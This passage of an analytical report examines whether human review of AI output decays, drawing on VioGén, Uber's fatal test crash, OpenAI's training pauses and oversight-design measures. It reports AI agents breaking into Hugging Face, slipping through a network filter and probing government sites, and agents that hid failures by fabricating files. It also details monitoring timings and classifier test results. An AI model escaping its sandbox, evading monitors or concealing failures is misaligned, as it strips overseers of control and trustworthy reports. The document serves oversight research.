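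A single figure also cannot show whether the officers' review has weakened over time or was always weak. AlgorithmWatch reports that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely on the software blindly. That would make their review weak, but it doesn't show when the weakness began. Workload may also have put pressure on the review, but it is impossible to say how much without figures for officers' time.

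Individual tragedies are hard to interpret too. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low risk score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024) describes her case but also says that VioGén, the software that produced the score, has reduced repeat attacks overall. If so, officers who usually follow the software may be protecting women better than if they relied on their own judgement. Even when a system estimates risk accurately, the partners of some women it rates as low risk will later attack them.

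It is disputed whether the people who built and used the system learned of errors. Gemma Galdón Clavell of Eticas told ABC News that the system's engineers never had data on what happened to women after they received a score. If that is right, the engineers could not have learned from the software's mistakes, but individual officers may still have heard about some of their own. ABC News also reports that Eticas found 71 women whose current or former partners had killed them after they received a score of medium, low or negligible. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many women received those scores and how many of the women killed had received higher ones.

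The Spanish authorities may have the records to answer these questions. Eticas (2024) says in the full audit that it offered to examine the system from the inside, confidentially and free of charge. Officials welcomed the offer but did not act on it, and in 2021 Eticas began working out from the outside how the system behaved.

### From two operators to one

In Uber's self-driving tests, the reviewer was an operator who sat behind the wheel and could override the software at any moment. On 18 March 2018, one of the test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data, video of the operator and many of the company's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019),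 is therefore much more informative than the public evidence on Cigna or VioGén.

Uber's original standard was fairly demanding on paper. Each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Operators trained for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course where motorised dummies represented pedestrians. They had to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Uber banned phones and installed a camera facing the driver's seat.

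In September and October 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, because it had installed a tablet that simplified note-taking and it wanted to run more cars. This was a case of reduced review rather than decay. The remaining operator had more to do and had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Uber probably also weakened supervision when it removed the colleague who sat beside the operator. Managers rarely watched the camera videos, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a possible violation. That colleague had been the person best placed to report an operator for using a phone.

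Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell how many checks it made or whether violations were becoming more common.

The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

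Uber was relying heavily on that reaction. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the collision, assuming perfect sensors, and the factory-fitted system avoided it in 17 of them.

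The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency and criticised Uber for not guarding against it. One would expect attention to fade over dozens of uneventful trips along the same road, but an operator could also start watching television in the first week. The investigators found no evidence that Uber had looked at any of this operator's videos before the crash, so there is no earlier measurement of her attention for comparison. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

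The wish to run more cars was one source of pressure, and there may have been others. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, three former operators described the work as arduous. Operators would seldom have learned from their lapses, because looking away had no consequences when the software handled the situation correctly.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When tests resumed in December 2018, each car again had two people. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, reactivated Volvo's emergency braking, and created a separate safety department. At the time of the NTSB's report, it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles an hour.

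Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The balancing loop eventually worked, but it started only after a person had died.

### OpenAI stops its training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company's first response was to stop its most advanced models from working on research tasks in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run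 remained on hold.

OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company does not report that staff had grown careless.

Under OpenAI's new rules, automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the run immediately if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

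Under this rule, an alert at OpenAI that nobody resolves should stop the run, even if the reviewers have run out of time. By contrast, a busy police officer who does nothing leaves VioGén's score in place, and an Uber operator who did nothing let the car drive on.

Even so, staff may rush when they apply the rule. If each alert takes 30 minutes to investigate, one team can deal with 16 in an eight-hour day. If 32 arrive, the team can pause half the runs or spend 15 minutes on each alert. Pauses are expensive, so the team will be under pressure to declare a false alarm quickly. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many alerts the staff receive.

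The August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that it had assumed in its safety case both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

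OpenAI announced the wider pause under outside pressure. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that hours earlier the company had disclosed a review of unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. Lawmakers and technology experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

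OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a run now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

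Some of these measures reduce the need for human attention instead of making reviewers more attentive. A model with no internet connection can't send anything online while a reviewer is distracted, unless it finds another way to connect. OpenAI is also paying more attention to errors that have not yet caused harm. It has been testing its own systems for ways a model could escape, and in October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in those systems. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

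The incidents were probably not the only reason for the stricter rules. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classifies as critical, and it might have tightened its controls even without the incidents. Most of the evidence about the new rules comes from OpenAI itself. The rules are also only a few months old, which is too short a time to know whether staff will still investigate alerts carefully after seeing hundreds of them.

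### Where the evidence of decay runs out

None of the four cases documents a gradual decline like the one in the model.

| | Review at the start | Evidence of decline | Did errors come back? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Doctors signed denials without the patient's file | None | Rarely, through appeals | Thin by design |
| VioGén | Officers could change the score | One figure, no trend | Not to the engineers, according to Eticas | Too few records to tell |
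| Uber | Two trained operators per car | One operator removed; distraction with no earlier measurement | Rarely, until the crash | Reduced, and possibly decayed |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of the runs it considered riskiest | None; incidents exposed gaps | Yes, from July onwards | Tightened after incidents |

Uber comes closest. Its supervisors could have learned whether operators were looking away more often by watching a random sample of videos every month and recording those with no violations as well as those with violations. For VioGén, the useful record would be the share of scores that officers changed each year, together with what later happened to the women concerned.

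### Why scandals are a poor guide to frequency

Most people hear about failed review only when somebody dies or an insider talks. ProPublica's reporting drew on internal documents and former employees, and the NTSB investigated Uber because one of its cars had killed someone. Reporters have little reason to ask for records from a company whose reviewers stay careful for ten years.

Suppose review has decayed at 100 out of 1,000 organisations. Over some period, 5% of these have a scandal, compared with 0.5% of the other 900. That makes 5 scandals where review has decayed and 4.5 elsewhere. Even if every investigation were accurate, anyone who judged by the scandals would conclude that review had decayed in more than half of all organisations, when the true share is a tenth.

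Hindsight adds to the problem. After a crash, investigators look for earlier lapses and usually find some, such as the phone rule violations by 18 Uber operators. Other companies may have had just as many violations without a crash, but nobody has reviewed their videos.

Scandals also make review that was always cursory look as if it has declined. An investigation typically shows how bad review was at one moment, and readers then assume it used to be better. Someone who learns that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim may picture the same doctors reading files a decade earlier, but for many of these claims they never did.

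This doesn't mean decay is rare. In the example, 95 of the 100 organisations where review has decayed never have a scandal, and they might be slightly harming many people who never complain. To estimate how common decay is, researchers have to choose organisations or reviewers before knowing the outcomes. The code-review studies by He and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues come closer to this because neither started from a disaster, but they counted approvals and comments without knowing how many errors the reviewers had missed.

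## How far these models can be trusted

There is no documented case of gradual decline, so the argument that human review of AI weakens over time relies heavily on models of other kinds of work, such as lending, engineering and software development.

The arithmetic carries over easily, because in any line of work an hour spent on repairs can't be spent on anything else. It is less certain that people will behave the same way under pressure. Staff at the British lending centre lowered their standards when they were busy and did not raise them again, but reviewers of AI-written code might respond differently, for example by handing the repairs to an agent.

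Landry and Sterman tried a similar transfer in *The Capability Trap* (2017), applying the idea to foster care, prisons, schools, health care and public infrastructure. Earlier empirical work had concentrated on technical systems, where performance depends heavily on the state of the equipment. Landry and Sterman hypothesise that the trap is just as common where performance depends on people's knowledge, skill and motivation, which would include review teams. In one of their examples, a former head of Washington's transport authority recalled that two-thirds of the people due at a safety training session wouldn't turn up because their managers needed them elsewhere.

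Landry and Sterman present these cases as a reason to do more research, not as definitive evidence. They also warn that not every "death spiral" is a capability trap. For example, a company that raises prices after losing customers may lose more of them and raise prices again. If it also cut its review team to save money, review would get worse, but falling sales would be the cause.

### How modellers test a model

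*Model validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) defines validation as establishing confidence that a model is useful for its purpose. Modellers first test the structure by comparing each equation with published research and what people know about the real system, and by checking that the units balance. They also try extreme conditions, because it is often easier to predict what an organisation would do with no staff than what it will do in an ordinary week. They compare the model's behaviour with records only after these tests.

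The order matters because a model can match the records by accident. Barlas wants "right behavior for the right reasons", so a model fails if one of its equations contradicts a known cause, even if its output fits perfectly. When modellers compare output with records, they look for patterns, such as a trend or the height of a peak, rather than the exact value in a given week. Standard statistical tests are practically useless for a single collapse, so modellers have to compare the shapes of the graphs. A matching shape is fairly weak evidence, since many different structures can produce one rise and one fall.

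The small model of review decay passes some of these tests. Its units balance, and repair time falls to zero if the AI makes no errors. But repair time is also zero if the team has no reviewers, even though every faulty output escapes, because the model leaves out repairs that nobody has time to do. The model also allots about 20 hours to review each output when a team has ten a week, which is unrealistic but harmless.

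Barlas also recommends checking whether the real system would be as sensitive to a parameter as the model is. The small model has no tipping point if repairs are quick, so a team that hasn't measured its repair times can't use the model to find out whether it faces a tipping point.

The models differ in how much data they use.

| Model | Relation to data |
|---|---|
| Oliva and Sterman, bank lending | Parameters estimated from one centre's records |
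| Rahmandad, software products | Built from interviews and records at the company whose products it explains |
| Morrison, engine plant | Reproduces a rise and relapse seen in one pilot group |
| Repenning, product development | Reproduces lasting firefighting, with a priority rule taken from real firms |
| Rudolph and Repenning, interruptions | Reproduces a sudden collapse like those in accounts of disasters |
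| Gan and Gan, reviewer skill | Illustrative numbers |
| Bartolucci and Vivo, review queues | Illustrative numbers in the examples used here |
| The small model of review decay | Illustrative numbers |

Only the bank study gives a well-supported estimate of how strongly people reacted, and it covers one workplace. The others show that a mechanism could produce a certain pattern. Barlas (2016) calls a well-tested model "a reliable laboratory" but adds that success in practice doesn't automatically follow.

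### Explaining a decline after the fact

A critic could say that no result can count against a loop diagram, because the diagram always includes both a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop. If review gets worse, the modeller can say the reinforcing loop was stronger, and if review holds up, that the balancing loop was.

This criticism is fair when the diagram is drawn after the event. But different loops predict different timing, and researchers can write those predictions down in advance. If repairs are taking hours from review, repair time should rise before the detection rate falls. If reviewers are habituating, the detection rate should fall even when the workload is steady. If they are losing skill, they should do worse than before even with unlimited time. If a team's detection rate fell while its repair hours and skill stayed constant, that would be evidence against the repair and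 skill-loss explanations.

Most of the factory and software research started from a known outcome instead, so it is better at suggesting explanations than at testing them.

### Error rates that keep changing

The small model keeps the AI's error rate at 10% while reviewers lose skill over months. Real AI systems change faster than that, so by the time reviewers have lost much of their skill, the AI may make so few errors that the loss hardly matters.

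This objection makes any forecast of when a team will reach its limit nearly worthless. It is less convincing as a reason to stop worrying, because organisations can use a better AI to produce more. Suppose output doubles each time the error rate halves, so the AI always makes 40 errors a week. These are the results in the small model once the team has settled at each level.

| Outputs a week | Error rate | Escaped errors a week | Escaped errors, as a share of outputs |
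|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 6 | 1.6% |
| 800 | 5% | 15 | 1.9% |
| 1,600 | 2.5% | 27 | 1.7% |

The AI has become four times as accurate, but reviewers miss errors in about the same share of its outputs as before, because they have much less time to check each output.

Better technology also gives an organisation less reason to maintain its reviewers' skill. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with the best automated checker missed 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15% for one with the weakest checker. When the checker was unavailable, the organisation with the best checker missed 41.3% of errors and the one with the weakest missed 23%. If their assumptions are right, rapid improvement lowers the average harm but makes outages more harmful.

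### Incidents, audits and liability

Uber went back to two operators per car after the fatal crash, and OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents escaped. Perhaps weakened review will usually recover elsewhere too, because incidents force managers to act, auditors find the problem, or courts make neglect expensive.

Incidents can take a long time to have this effect. Landry and Sterman describe the case of Washington's metro, where accidents had killed more than 15 people since 1982. In January 2015, a passenger died from smoke inhalation after a fire trapped a train in a tunnel. Federal inspectors found that staff had missed scheduled maintenance and that dust had built up in the ventilation shafts. In March 2016, after a similar fire, the general manager closed the whole system for 29 hours. Unlike a tunnel fire, a faulty approval may cause harm that nobody traces back to it.

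Liability makes organisations pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Gan and Gan simulate two organisations with the same medium-quality checker. If the checker fails, the organisation that bears all the harm from missed errors detects 50% of errors, while the one that bears 30% of the harm detects only 23%. But full liability doesn't guarantee good review, since another organisation, which has the best checker, also bears all the harm and still gives up routine practice.

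Audits are the strongest part of the objection because they can find problems before an accident. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their licence active, and they take an operating test every year. But auditors need the right records. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

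### AI reviewers and shared errors

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier worked as well in long sessions as in short ones. If AI reviewers can do most of the reading, a shortage of human reviewing time may no longer matter much.

AI reviewers add capacity, but they can also create work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes how detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code, and somebody may have to check each false alarm. A more serious problem is that an AI reviewer may miss errors that the AI author made.

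Two independent checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in a hundred. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) hypothesises that an AI author and an AI reviewer from the same family are not independent because they share an architecture, training data and a reward signal. Without a separate specification, the reviewer also has only the code itself to check the code against.

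Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. Let a be the share of items that the author gets wrong, b the share that the reviewer would get wrong, and r the correlation between their errors. Then

faulty and approved = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose the author model and the reviewer model are each wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), 1% of items are faulty but approved, so the reviewer catches 90% of the author's errors. If r is 0.36, 4.2% of items are faulty but approved, and the reviewer catches only 58%, even though its own error rate is still 10%.

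The correlation of 0.36 is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family, using one type of probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity). They tested 15 openly available models on fixed true-or-false claims. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, which would raise the catch rate in the example to 67%.

Pairing models from different families made little difference in Gorbett and colleagues' data. When two models came from the same family, both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of probe, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they were related. The models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when models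 judge each other's work.

A different model seems to help more when the task is to find errors in finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But one review from each model did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer.

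More capable models may have more errors in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes became more similar as capability rose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Neither paper covers models from late 2026. A better AI reviewer could still miss fewer errors overall, even if a larger share of those it misses are ones that the AI that produced the work would also miss.

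The same problem can affect the person who reviews after the AI. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors, and a person working alone would catch 70. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 6 errors. If the AI misses mainly the plausible-looking errors that people also miss, both could miss as many as 20. An organisation therefore has to test the AI and the person together.

### Output that adapts to the reviewer

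The older models also leave out the effect that inspectors' oversights can have on the work they inspect, and better numbers cannot fix this. Developers often train AI on people's judgements of its work, so an AI system's output, unlike a machined part, can change because inspectors tend to overlook a certain kind of flaw.

Mitchell and colleagues described this loop in August 2026. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success. If enough training data comes from such approvals, the next model will tend to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approvals more likely. This can happen without the developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval but the real aim is a correct action that somebody has examined properly.

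Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" loop, and the evidence for it is indirect. They cite research in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that validated them too readily. In another study, people favourably rated conversations that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Agents have also concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. These findings make parts of the loop plausible, but none shows that approvals from tired reviewers made a later model's errors harder to catch.

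How strong the loop is depends on how much developers train on approvals from everyday work. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from AI models, which they think makes human feedback a less reliable corrective. The shift would also weaken this loop, since fewer human approvals would reach the training data. Where the loop operates, it runs through the developer, so a company with careful reviewers could still receive a model shaped by hurried reviewers elsewhere.

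To test this directly, researchers would train two copies of a model, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from hurried ones. A single group of people would then review work from both copies, without knowing which copy produced it, and the researchers would compare how many real errors the group missed in each copy's work.

### Models of AI use at work

A few researchers have begun to model AI use directly. *From challenges to opportunities* (Ðula, Berberena and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software developer who can work alone or with an AI. The developer normally receives five tasks a week, each taking 8 hours alone or 6.4 with the AI. When the load rises to seven tasks, the developer turns to the AI, finds it works and trusts it more. In another run, the AI is twice as fast, but the backlog ends up slightly larger because the developer needs the AI less often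 and so comes to trust it more slowly.

The 6.4 hours comes from published research, but Ðula and colleagues assumed most of the other values. They acknowledge they haven't validated the model's predictions with data from people at work. The simulated AI never makes an error, so trusting it is always justified and the model can't be used to study missed errors.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built their model from practitioners' beliefs. They collected 38,709 public articles and Reddit threads, used an AI system to label the themes in a sample of 3,100, and then worked out the causal links largely by hand. The model has 26 factors and 67 links, three of which are contested. In one of its loops, much like the capability trap, heavy workloads make reviews shallower, and shallow reviews give reviewers less chance to build skill. In the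 model, scepticism about AI-written code works against this by making reviewers read the code more closely.

This resemblance is only weak support for the older models, because the sources are opinions, some from companies with products to sell and some possibly written by AI. Agarwal and colleagues describe the result as a proposed theory that still needs testing. The theory also has no time delays, so it can't predict how quickly review would decline.

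The researchers turned to theory because their own GitHub data were so hard to interpret. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. This seems to conflict with the habituation Yu and colleagues reported. Both findings could be right, since people may be reviewing more changes but reviewing each one less thoroughly.

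The result also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who started the agent. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

### Measuring decay and justified trust

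If reviewers approve more of an AI's work than they did a year ago, their organisation first needs to know the AI's true error rate to judge whether their trust is justified. Experts can estimate this rate by re-examining a random sample of approved and rejected outputs.

The organisation also needs to know whether reviewers can still tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Planted errors are not enough for this, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. Gan and Gan therefore count false alarms as well, meaning sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. They combine the two in a standard sensitivity index, written d′ (which is different from the detection rate, d):

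d′ = z(share of planted errors caught) − z(share of sound outputs rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The table shows how one reviewer's results might change.

| | Planted errors caught | Sound outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Later, if more lenient | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Later, if less able to tell them apart | 50% | 16% | 1 |

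The detection rate falls equally in both later cases. The lenient reviewer still separates good work from bad as well as before, and may be right to reject less if the AI has improved. If d′ has fallen, the reviewer may be reading less closely or may have lost skill. Repeating the test with ample time helps to distinguish these causes, because d′ should stay low if the reviewer has lost skill. Testing with and without an AI checker would also show how much the reviewer depends on it.

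The extra approvals are probably justified if the true error rate has fallen and approved outputs contain no more faults than before. Review has decayed if the error rate is unchanged but d′ has fallen and more faults are getting through. The experiment with silent defects showed that reviewers' own confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements.

The tests need to be fairly large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 at the performance level Gan and Gan use as an example. A test of this size can detect a fall in d′ from 2 to 1, but not a small monthly decline. To learn whether the AI caused the decline, Gan and Gan propose introducing it to teams in random order and testing all the teams repeatedly, so that teams still waiting for it serve as a comparison.

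Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge individual performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on spotting the planted errors. Such tests also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If an AI's work has adapted to its reviewers, its remaining errors may be of other kinds, so the slower re-examination of real outputs becomes more important.

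## What the models imply for the design of oversight

Nobody seems to have published a long trial of any measure to counter the decline of human review of AI. The evidence comes from airports, patent offices and tests of automated approval, and each covers only part of the question of whether such measures work. Most of the measures also take up reviewers' time, so a team already short of time can make its shortage worse by adopting them.

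### Limits on output

A limit on output acts on the loop in which rising volume shortens each review. Naito distinguishes measures that change the size of the review load from those that change its growth rate. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity stays constant, even a permanent 95% cut postpones overload by only 11.4 years. A cap on the number of items stops the growth in volume, so the load can rise only if each item takes longer to review.

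The cap should depend on the hours reviewers have left after repairs. In the small model, managers could guarantee 20 minutes for every review and accept only as many outputs as fit:

V = 60 × (H − repair hours) ÷ 20

The team with 200 hours then settles at about 500 outputs a week. If a bad week leaves it with 80 hours of repairs, it accepts 360 outputs the next week and 528 the week after, and is soon back to about 500. When the same team had to review 800 outputs every week regardless of repairs, 80 hours of repairs came early in its collapse. Under the cap, repairs reduce the number of reviews but not their quality, so there is no tipping point.

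The evidence that caps work is indirect. Patent examiners who get less time per application do worse, which suggests that protecting that time would help. In 2026 the preprint site arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month, but Naito reports no results from this. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed parameters, a cap combined with a queue for extra places delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most of the simulated cases, this advantage disappeared if the effect on the load faded within about six years.

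A cap means that some useful work arrives late or never. It also gives people a reason to put more into each item. If a company allows 400 pull requests a week, developers can submit larger ones. Naito therefore proposes measuring the load by several countable features, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references.

Managers can also weaken the guarantee itself by setting it from recent averages. It will then fall as reviewers spend less time on each review, which is what happened to the standard at the British lending centre. Timing a few careful reviews each quarter would give managers a better basis for setting it.

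### Review by risk and by sample

Having people read only the riskier outputs also reduces the load. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Only the rest, including most shell commands, go to a classifier.

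This should also slow habituation, since people no longer approve long series of trivial items. But the benefit depends on how few faulty outputs the sorting leaves unread. In the earlier example with 800 outputs, leaving half unread was worthwhile only if fewer than about 3.6% of that half were faulty.

A random sample can test that. If experts examine 82 outputs from the unread half and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.6%. Reviews of 30 minutes each would take 41 hours in total, which a team could spread over two months. The team may well need a larger sample, because even if the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding no faults in 82 outputs would be only about one in five.

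Sorting work by risk can create its own feedback loop. Work labelled low-risk gets through faster, so people have a reason to apply the label generously, and the share of work that nobody reads grows. An AI update can also make last month's sample useless, so sampling has to continue for as long as work is sorted this way.

### Hours reserved for repair

An organisation can break the firefighting loop by giving repairs their own staff.

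Suppose the team that has settled at 700 outputs a week permanently reserves 96 of its 200 hours for review and 104 for repair, which is its current split. Volume then rises to 1,000 for one week, and the missed errors create 182 hours of repair work. When review and repair drew on the same hours, this surge stopped review altogether within eight weeks. With the hours divided, reviewers are back to about 8 minutes per output the following week, and 78 hours of repairs wait in a queue.

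Those 78 hours stay in the queue until someone adds capacity, and customers live with the faults in the meantime. But managers can see a queue of known faults, whereas they can't see shorter reviews.

The two software products that Rahmandad compared are consistent with this, since urgent repairs took up far more of the struggling team's capacity, though neither team tested a reserve. Detecting faults is not enough. In 31% of the 95 failed agent runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something flagged a problem but no response removed the faulty state. AI agents were mostly responsible for detection and repair in those runs, so the comparison with human teams is loose.

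A separate repair team can also weaken review because reviewers no longer see the consequences of what they missed, so the team should report each fault to the person who approved the work. The team will also look idle in quiet weeks, and a manager who needs staff elsewhere may reassign its members.

### Protected time for unaided work

Regular work without AI is meant to counter the capability trap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to maintain the expertise that reviewers need, and suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. There is almost no direct evidence on how much practice people need to stay good at reviewing AI output.

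Reviewers can get practice from ordinary work by recording their own answer before they see the AI's, which also makes the AI's answer less likely to influence them. If they do this for one output in ten and it adds 30 minutes each time, a team with 400 outputs a week spends 20 hours on it, as much as the team in the earlier example spent on upkeep. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so some reviewers will probably look at the AI's answer first.

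The small model suggests that an overloaded team can't simply add such practice. Spending 20 of the 200 hours on practice lowers the limit from 722 outputs a week to 650. Two years without practice, which reduces skill from 90% to 71%, lowers it only to about 679. A team close to its limit therefore needs fewer outputs to review or more staff before it sets aside time for practice. Otherwise, the practice may cause the overload it was meant to prevent.

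### Rotation and breaks

Airport screeners, who look for weapons and explosives in X-ray images of bags, already rotate. European rules let them screen for only 20 minutes at a time before they take a break or move to another position. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, examined whether screeners need to stop that often.

In a one-hour laboratory task, airport screeners who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes did no better than those who worked straight through. In a four-month field study, screeners caught a smaller share of threats as a session went on, but only when they had to view many images per minute. Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The two studies suggest that time per item matters more than session length, although reading code or a contract may tire people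 differently.

These results concern tiredness within an hour, whereas habituation to AI output may develop over months. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how many of the reviews of an agent's code any one person does, but they did not test this. New reviewers know less about the project, so they need longer for each review or miss more. If everyone rotates often enough, nobody may know the project well, which is the loop of lost learning that Morrison described at the engine plant.

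### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports also have long experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was planted.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport. The software had altered the images of about 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. An earlier study had found this link in one dataset but not in another, so the new result is useful but probably doesn't settle the question.

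A score was reasonably reliable (0.7) after about 100 planted images. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. For scores that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

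Reviewers of AI output see far fewer items than screeners, who see hundreds of bags a day. Someone who reads 80 outputs a week, 3% of them with planted errors, would take about ten months to see 100 planted errors and more than three years to see 390. The reviewer's skill could have changed by then, so planted errors are a poor way to judge individuals. A team that reviews 400 outputs a week, with the same share of planted errors, would see 100 in about eight weeks, enough to estimate its detection rate to within about seven percentage points.

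Planted errors may also counteract habituation. If 1% of an AI's outputs are faulty, altering another 3% makes errors four times as common, and reviewers find out at once when they miss a planted one. This kind of feedback helped people catch silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But the airport study tested whether planted images measure performance, and did not compare screeners with and without them.

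Reviewing 12 altered outputs a week takes about six hours, and someone has to invent the errors. With code, someone also has to remove the planted faults before anyone uses it. Airport screening avoids this step because its planted bombs are only images on a screen.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method, and screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A reviewer who gets better at spotting planted errors will score higher but may be no better at finding real ones.

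### Tests of automated approval

Automated approval replaces the tired human reviewer. Anthropic published the most complete tests of this approach in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for many users.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | The classifier blocked 937 (89%); people rejected 143 |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12% at first, 7% after Anthropic strengthened it |
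| 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs to hijack the agent with hidden instructions | None succeeded |
| Real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged | Serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 2.4% with auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval |

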